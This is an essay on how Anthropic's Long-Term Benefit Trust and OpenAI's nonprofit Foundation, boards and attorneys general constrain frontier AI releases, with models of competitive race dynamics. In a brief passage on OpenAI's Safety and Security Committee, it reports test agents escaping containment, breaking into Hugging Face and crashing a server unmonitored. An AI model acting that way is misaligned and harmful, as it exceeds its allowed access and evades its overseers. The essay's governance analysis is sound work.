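The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. It pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the charter and described the absence of anything worse as slightly reassuring, but maintained the original concerns.

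Calling the Trust "powerless" was probably too strong. A supermajority is hard to assemble, and shareholders who abolished the Trust because it had delayed a dangerous model would draw attention to the danger. The trustees could also resign in protest. But outsiders could not estimate the Trust's power without knowing how many votes it took to remove it, and Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing the number.

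Secrecy was still a problem two years later, in October 2026, when loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the Trust could elect. loops argued that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI. The prospectus then disclosed a good deal about the share classes and how trustees are selected. This was useful, but Anthropic disclosed it because it wanted to sell stock, and securities law requires disclosure for the sake of investors.

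Morley and his co-authors defend the way trustees are selected by comparing the Trust to a nonprofit hospital and citing the trustees' one-year terms. A short term makes it easier to drop an inactive trustee without a fight. But the trustees vote on each other's reappointment, so annual terms do little to correct a mistake they all share.

The company also has a say in who oversees it, and that say may be growing. Trustees must now notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing a new trustee, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. She can do so because the Trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement that the committee's members be independent of management.

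Such notice is not a veto, and it makes sense because the company may know that a candidate has an undisclosed conflict of interest or could not work with the other trustees. The trustees could get the same information by publishing candidates' names and inviting comments from everyone, including people whom Anthropic's models have harmed.

Anthropic defends the founders' extra votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." They did build the company around concern about AI, and they gave up some control when they created the Trust. But the argument is weaker for an arrangement that could last decades, because a founder who has spent twenty years competing with other AI companies may judge risks differently than when they started the company. If that happens, the Trust is the only body at Anthropic with the formal power to replace a majority of the board,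 and the founders can overrule it with employees' help.

### Whose judgment the trustees use

When announcing Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". A check can protect people without representing them. Representatives usually get their authority from the people they speak for, who can replace them if they do the job badly, but the public did not choose the trustees and cannot remove them.

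The Trust can still be useful to the public. Many institutions, such as courts and central banks, protect people who have no vote in them. Bernanke was not elected to lead the Federal Reserve, but the president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him. He testified to Congress, and the Fed published minutes of its meetings on interest rates. The trustees are similarly independent but do not have a similar duty to explain themselves.

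Founders and investors would gain from an early release, which tempts them to give outsiders' losses too little weight. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they do not face this temptation unless they hope for jobs or donations from the company later. The directors they elect may well face it, because Anthropic's rule against a financial interest covers only the trustees.

A trustee with no stake in the answer still has to decide what it is, and members of the public may want different things. A cancer patient may want a new model released immediately because it could speed up research, while someone who works at a power station may want months of tests to make sure criminals cannot use it to attack the grid. The trustees have to choose between them using their own values. The present trustees are eminent Americans who run or advise large institutions, and their views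 on how much risk is acceptable may differ from those of people in Lagos or Jakarta, who would also live with the consequences.

The Trust therefore replaces the judgment of people who profit from Anthropic with that of a few people who do not. This is probably an improvement when profit would lead the company astray. It helps less when the founders and the trustees make the same mistake, which is fairly likely because the company picked the first trustees and trustees have picked their successors since.

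Anthropic could make the Trust more representative without letting shareholders control it. It could let outside organizations nominate one or two trustees, or have the trustees publish their reasons whenever they appoint or remove a director. It could also amend the trust agreement to let a public official, such as a state attorney general, enforce it.

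## A nonprofit parent under state supervision: OpenAI

OpenAI already answers to two state attorneys general, because its parent is a charity. A charity has no owners, and its directors hold its property for a public purpose. If a collector leaves her paintings to a nonprofit museum and its directors sell them cheaply to a friend, visitors have lost something, but they usually can't sue. The state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, as Pennsylvania's did to block the sale of Hershey.

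The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California law gives its attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

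Unlike the directors of an ordinary public-benefit corporation (PBC), the Foundation's directors owe the public a duty that an official can enforce without owning shares. But charity law gives that official power over the Foundation, not over the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The official can use that power to influence the business only through the Foundation's rights, which are narrower than they used to be.

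### From nonprofit to public-benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger projects. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and the nonprofit had a right to anything above the cap. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

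In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business. A new PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October in response to news of the plan. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets.

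On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings attributes this change partly to pressure from her and Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, objected that the revised plan would weaken the directors' duty. The old company had to put the mission first, but a PBC's directors would only have to balance it against profit unless the charter said otherwise. The attorneys general then obtained a charter clause that puts the mission first, but only in decisions about safety and security. Both said they would not object to the deal, and OpenAI completed it on October 28, 2025.

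| | Company of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | No more than a minority shareholder's | Appoints the board and can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion of stock | 26% and a warrant |

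Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes a longer version of this comparison. It calls the result a substantial improvement on the plan of December 2024 but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgments are reasonable, because the nonprofit kept much more than OpenAI first offered it but much less than it had before.

### What the nonprofit gave up and received

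The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that this made the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropies ever. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to the profits above the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in full, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the caps limited investors to $2 trillion in total, and the nonprofit owned 2 percent of everything below that. If the company earned its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If the company earned them $10 trillion, the nonprofit would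 have received about $8 trillion under the old terms and would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant is worth.

The new terms are therefore better for the public if OpenAI does well, but probably worse if it becomes extremely rich. The caps were meant for that latter case, in which AI might have replaced much paid work.

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. Their claim is probably too strong, because Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal before she decided not to object. But her announcement includes no estimate of what the nonprofit gave up, and OpenAI has not published the warrant's full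 terms, so outsiders cannot check whether the nonprofit received fair value.

The nonprofit also lost direct control over AGI, a loss that is hard to price. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market if that was best for humanity. Now it would have to do so through its power over safety decisions or by replacing the company's directors.

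### Who appoints and removes the directors

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised Bonta. Jennings's Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same terms. Under both, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, which it does through its Class N shares. These are separate from its 26 percent stake, so the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still choose the board, as Aguilar and Bracy point out.

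The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most new classes of stock that give holders a vote for directors.

According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors with two-thirds of all shareholder votes, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take nine-tenths of the votes the Foundation does not hold, which is impossible without Microsoft's support.

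Even if shareholders removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. So they can punish a director for giving up $350 million to delay a release, but they cannot choose a successor who would refuse to do the same. But their power to remove directors will grow as OpenAI sells more stock. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15 percent, the other shareholders would need less than four-fifths of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold to remove a director.

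### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors does little to check them if the same people run the Foundation. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

The two roles come with different duties. If the decision in the release example somehow did not count as a safety decision, a director of the company could lawfully vote for the release after balancing the shareholders' $350 million gain against the outsiders' expected $950 million loss. As a director of the Foundation, she would then have to ask whether the company's directors, herself included, had betrayed the mission badly enough to be replaced.

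The memorandum addresses this conflict with annual training from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, filled that role on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

The Foundation had by then added two directors who serve on both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Both run companies that are such large customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The other two can object but cannot replace anyone alone.

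A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the deal, when Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally owned Cerebras stock. A contract like this isn't necessarily bad for the public, but it gives directors one more reason to want the company to grow quickly.

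The consumer group Public Citizen thought the nonprofit's control was already a formality. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written before the terms were final, argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and soon lost the fight over his return. The overlap between the boards supports this view. The best evidence against it is that the Foundation's safety committee has delayed models.

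### Safety decisions that leave out profit

On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires directors to "consider only the Mission". They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

This rule is much stricter than ordinary balancing. A PBC's board can usually choose *w*, the weight it gives to outsiders' losses, and a board with a low *w* could release the model in the example. Under OpenAI's safety clause, the board must leave out the shareholders' $350 million and consider only the outsiders' $950 million loss, so it should wait. It should also wait if it thinks the chance of an accident is 0.3 percent instead of 1 percent, because outsiders still lose $285 million on average.

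The clause also changes what a plaintiff could prove. Minutes showing that the directors discussed the $350 million would be evidence of a breach in a safety decision at OpenAI, whereas at an ordinary PBC they would show that the directors were doing their job. Directors may respond by still considering the money but leaving it out of the minutes.

Leaving out profit can make a board too cautious. If the early release also brought outsiders $700 million of unpaid benefits, releasing now would be better overall, but under the clause the board would still have to wait, because outsiders would lose a net $250 million. This excess caution may be worth accepting to remove a strong temptation, especially when nobody can estimate the risk precisely.

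Once there are benefits to outsiders, the directors' estimate of the chance of an accident matters again. If they put it at 0.5 percent, the expected loss to outsiders is $475 million and the expected gain is $700 million. The board can then release the model and say, perhaps sincerely, that it considered only humanity's interests.

A director might also justify considering profit as a means to the mission, arguing that OpenAI needs the money from an early release to pay for safety research or to stay ahead of a less careful rival. The Foundation's 26 percent stake makes this argument easier to make, because its share of the $350 million is $91 million, which it could spend on curing diseases. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant, which rewards very fast growth, could bias the Foundation's decisions about releasing models. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in the company they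 oversee.

The clause applies only to decisions about "safety and security", which the company's charter does not define, according to Aguilar and Bracy. A decision to skip dangerous-capability tests plainly qualifies, but a decision to lobby against a safety law may not, although it could affect the public more. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying. Where the clause does not apply, the board returns to ordinary balancing and chooses its own *w*.

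### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation can also stop a release without replacing anyone. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum called for a contract between the Foundation and the company to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. At Anthropic, by contrast, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected.

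Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors see. In May 2026 he testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted.

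This is the best public evidence that any of the special arrangements at OpenAI or Anthropic has affected when a model was released. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reports it, leaves out when and why the committee used its power. A three-month delay that cost the company $350 million would show much more independence than a one-week delay for missing test results.

The committee's role in OpenAI's most serious known accident is unclear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents brought down an OpenAI server, which staff repaired before restarting the tests three days later. These were safety decisions on any sensible reading,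 but OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

The accident happened before any release, so the power to halt releases could not have helped. The committee's authority also covers the development of models, so it could have demanded better containment. But its members would have needed to know in time what was happening in a test that OpenAI's own monitors were not watching.

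Overseeing OpenAI is a lot to ask of part-time directors. When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, it found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor had testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors share the blame, because the memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

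The committee also depends on employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, told the committee that the way the company handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). This is one side of a dispute, but a committee that hears mainly from management will find it hard to tell who is right.

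Christiano's arrival gave the committee a specialist in making AI systems do what people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make this easier by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right and the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

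### What the attorneys general can do

The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. He can't veto the change, but he has time to sue before it takes effect, and he can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. California also gets notice if the Foundation or the company plans to move its headquarters out of the state.

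Senior people from the company must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a progress report at least annually, while Delaware's PBC statute requires only a report to shareholders every two years. OpenAI had not published its first progress report by September 2026.

According to Not For Private Gain, these terms may lead to more supervision than before, even though the attorneys general oversee a nonprofit with less control over the business. The attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors keep company directors who undermine the mission, or if the safety committee, for commercial reasons, fails to halt a dangerous release.

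The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep its promises. Bonta also reserved all his other rights, and his decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information. If that information was false, he could try to challenge the restructuring, but a court would hesitate to undo a deal in which investors had since put many billions of dollars.

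Only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and they can end it by agreeing in writing. A later attorney general friendlier to OpenAI could therefore give up these terms without asking the public, though charity law would still apply.

An attorney general also has local interests. Six of the memorandum's introductory clauses concern jobs, growth and other benefits to California, and OpenAI's first promise is to keep its headquarters there. Someone in Lagos is as much a beneficiary of the Foundation as someone in Los Angeles, but only the person in Los Angeles can vote for the attorney general who protects them both. A state that wants to keep a large employer may also hesitate to press it hard.

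California Attorney General Bonta said in 2025 that his office had secured concessions that ensure OpenAI uses charitable assets for their intended purpose and puts safety first (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His office has since confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it is investigating OpenAI. Its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names both the Foundation and the company, but the complaint relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which would also apply to a company without a nonprofit parent (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court under the 2025 terms.

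### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. According to Michigan Public (2026), a win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given his money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce.

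The jury did not have to decide who was right because it found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019, as the Daily Journal explains. The nine jurors reached their verdict in two hours after three weeks of testimony, according to Fortune (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk announced an appeal.

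The case therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders misused charitable property. The attorneys general did not settle this either, since they only decided not to object to the deal, and that is not a court ruling that it is lawful. After that decision, Musk's lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

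The public would be unwise to rely on donors for protection. A donor may wait too long to sue, or may have reasons to sue other than protecting the public. Musk owned a competing AI company, and a court order to dismantle OpenAI's business would have helped that company.

### The planned share offering

On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a stock-market listing "the most likely path" for the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

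Aguilar and Bracy asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its governance. They warned that investors would be buying into a company whose controlling charity must put its mission above the share price. Ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's, separately asked the commission for close scrutiny. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that the attorneys general were worried about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, because state pension funds would probably have to buy the stock.

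Both requests are meant to protect future shareholders, but the disclosures could also help everyone else. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed much about its Trust that it had kept private for years. OpenAI's prospectus could show what counts as a safety decision and whether the committee will keep its approval right after the listing.

A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation could still appoint the company's board through its Class N shares. But the memorandum protects that control only while the Foundation holds those shares, and it lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board.

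## How investors, staff and competitors constrain a willing board

Directors who are willing and legally able to stop a release still need engineers to build the next model, investors to pay for it and suppliers to provide the chips. They also have to consider what a delay would achieve if another company releases a similar model anyway.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. The nonprofit's six directors controlled the business, chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The three directors from outside the company owned no part of it. Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year and many employees held a share in future profits, but neither stake came with a vote.

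On Friday, November 17, OpenAI directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The directors gave the staff almost no further explanation.

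On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe this as a plan to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and think many of OpenAI's top researchers would have followed. The same day, OpenAI's staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

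Many OpenAI employees also had money at stake while Altman was gone. The company had been arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million, but it would have been worth very little if everyone else had left for Microsoft. The sale was in doubt during Altman's absence and went ahead after he came back.

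Altman returned to OpenAI four days after his dismissal. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat. Microsoft then obtained a nonvoting board seat, which it later gave up.

Everyone agrees on this sequence of events, but people still dispute the motives. An independent review, of which OpenAI published only a summary, found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Sutskever later testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that one former director said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". These accounts are compatible, because a board cannot oversee safety if it doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it.

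The employees' motives are harder to establish, because a signature doesn't show why someone signed. In their letter, they accused the directors of undermining the company's mission. Some probably signed to protect their shares, some out of loyalty to Altman or anger at an unexplained decision, and some because nearly all their colleagues had.

If the review is right, the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, so we cannot infer from the episode how staff would react if it tried to. The episode still shows that people with no vote could reverse a decision that the board had the legal right to make.

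### Leverage without votes

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have guarded against the wrong threat. They protected their boards from shareholders' votes and lawsuits, but not from the pressure that employees and business partners can exert by leaving.

A board risks much less from an occasional delay than from a reputation for delaying, because a single delay would give employees little reason to leave. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its November offer price, so the $350 million at stake in the release example is about 0.02 percent of its value. An engineer with $5 million of stock would lose about $1,200, which is too little to change jobs over. But if investors concluded that the board would keep delaying models and the share price fell by a fifth, the engineer would lose $1 million.

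An AI engineer in California who leaves her company can probably find another employer nearby. The state refuses to enforce most contracts that bar people from working for a competitor, so a rival can hire her immediately. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that engineers are drawn by more than money. Even engineers who worry about AI's risks want to work on the most advanced systems, and a company that holds its models back may have less exciting work to offer.

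Investors have influence because AI companies keep needing money. Anthropic sold about $94 billion of stock in its offering. The buyers cannot outvote the founders, but they can refuse to buy more. If Anthropic wanted to raise another $50 billion after its share price had fallen by a fifth, it would have to issue 25 percent more shares than it would have before the fall. The extra shares would further dilute existing shareholders, including the staff. OpenAI has yet to hold its public offering, so it has a particular reason to avoid alarming investors.

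Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic worth about $219 billion and $201 billion at the offer price, and they also rent the company much of its computing power. Google could use its chips for its own models instead, so Anthropic's board has a reason to stay on good terms with Google even if it never makes a demand.

Google would not necessarily use this influence against caution. In the release example, a 13.4 percent shareholder loses about $47 million if Anthropic waits. But Google also sells competing models, and it might gain more than that from customers who would not wait for Anthropic's. A supplier that does not compete with its customer has a simpler interest in growth. One example is the chipmaker Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Large contracts like this also put pressure on the buyer, which generally must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell.

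Boards can reduce some of this pressure by holding more cash, using several suppliers and telling recruits that the company may delay its models. They can also explain their decisions. OpenAI's board might have kept more staff support in 2023 if it had given employees evidence for its accusation, although it would still have faced Microsoft's offer.

Employees can push for caution too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Some of them would probably support a board that delayed a model for safety. But they asked for tools that would slow every company, so their signatures don't show how many would accept a delay that hurt only their own employer. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that each company faces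 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

### When a competitor releases anyway

In the release example, waiting three months costs the company $350 million and saves outsiders an expected $950 million. These figures assume that nobody else would cause the same harm. Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, so 70 percent of the harm will happen whatever the company does. That 70 percent is the replacement effect. Waiting now saves outsiders only 30 percent of $950 million, or $285 million, which is less than the $350 million it costs the company. Even a board that values a dollar of outsiders' losses as highly as a dollar of profit would release the model.

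The board should wait if *w*(1 − *r*) × 950 is greater than 350, where *w* is the weight the board gives to outsiders' losses and *r* is the replacement effect.

| Replacement effect | Outsiders' saving if the company waits | Board waits if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $950m | 0.37 |
| 30% | $665m | 0.53 |
| 50% | $475m | 0.74 |
| 70% | $285m | 1.23 |
| 90% | $95m | 3.68 |

A board that gives outsiders full weight would wait only if the replacement effect was below about 63 percent. OpenAI's safety clause requires directors to ignore profit in safety decisions, so they would have to wait even if it was 90 percent. The company would then give up $350 million to save outsiders $95 million.

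The size of the replacement effect depends on the kind of harm. If criminals can use either model to write the same computer virus, holding one back achieves very little. But if the danger is that the company's own AI agents will escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, a rival's release does not cause that accident, and waiting prevents nearly all of the harm. The replacement effect can also exceed 100 percent, meaning that the delay does more harm than the release would have, if customers tired of waiting move to a more careless company.

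Directors can only guess at the replacement effect, since it depends on what competitors will do. This gives them another number they can choose to suit themselves. A board that wants to release the model can put the effect at 70 percent instead of 60, and nobody outside the company could prove the estimate wrong.

The rival's board can use the same argument. Suppose two identical companies each gain $350 million by releasing immediately. Outsiders lose $950 million if both companies do so and $665 million if only one does.

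| | Companies' combined gain | Outsiders' expected loss | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release now | $700m | $950m | −$250m |
| Only one releases now | $350m | $665m | −$315m |
| Both wait | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best result comes when both companies wait, and the worst when only one does. McDonnell and Rozenshtein made a similar point about catastrophic risks in 2024, writing that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does no good if Microsoft or Google rushes ahead. That is a little too strong, since one company's caution still prevents $285 million of harm in this example, although it costs more than it saves.

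The two companies can escape this trap more easily if their boards care more about outsiders. If both boards give outsiders full weight, a credible promise from each to wait is enough, because releasing alone would gain a company $350 million but cost outsiders $665 million. If both boards have a *w* of 0.5, they would count that $665 million loss as about $333 million, which is less than the $350 million gain, so each would break its promise unless a rule penalized doing so.

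### Coordination and influence

A law that made both companies wait would solve the problem within one country. The companies could also agree to wait, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will sell or when, because customers usually lose from such agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. He called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He wanted an American antitrust waiver, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

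This caution about cartels is reasonable, because two companies that want to charge customers more for old models could also announce that they were delaying new ones for safety. A government that granted a waiver would have to check that the companies used the delay for safety work.

Even without a law or an agreement, a company may influence its rivals by example. In the two-company example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will also wait if the company does. Waiting saves outsiders $950 million if the rival follows and $285 million if it doesn't, an average of about $352 million. A board that gives outsiders full weight would find this just enough to justify the $350 million cost. A board with a *w* of 0.5 would have to believe the chance was more than 60 percent. The rival might also hurry to win the waiting company's customers, which would make waiting less worthwhile.

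### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has partly tested what a willing company can do. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The delay is to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic can better protect the model from theft and make it behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about the delay in full.

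The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a six-week delay by Anthropic postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is about 6 percent of the time Anthropic gives up, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

Only part of the other 94 percent is a replacement effect. Competitors continue to train their models, but Anthropic's own researchers also continue to look for better methods, which they can use when training begins. The estimate also measures only the timing of dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the public benefits even if those capabilities arrive no later.

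Another of Anthropic's measures may provide more time. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the field, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The AI Futures Project estimates that if this rule applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain.

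Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost laughably short. He compares AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how near the danger is. If it is years away, a small slowdown leaves time for larger ones, but Amodei himself has warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

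The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. That added more than $100 billion to the company's value. Investors may have thought better security was worth a six-week wait, or that the delay would not affect sales. They may also have been reacting to other news. The board did not have to hold out against a falling share price, so the delay is little evidence of whether it would.

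Outsiders also can't tell how much difference the delay made. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the pretense if so. Anthropic could settle the question by showing outside evaluators its earlier training schedule.

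The delay was also the chief executive's own choice. It therefore shows that a willing company can slow down a little without losing its staff or investors, but not whether Anthropic's board could impose the same delay on a chief executive who objected.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main answer to the replacement effect is that Anthropic can change what its competitors do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports can help the public and governments oversee the industry. Good practices also attract good employees, which gives competitors a reason to adopt them.

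Amodei says that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down about her reason. After a few people do this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Competition for employees then benefits the public, because a company that falls behind on safety loses staff. The evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

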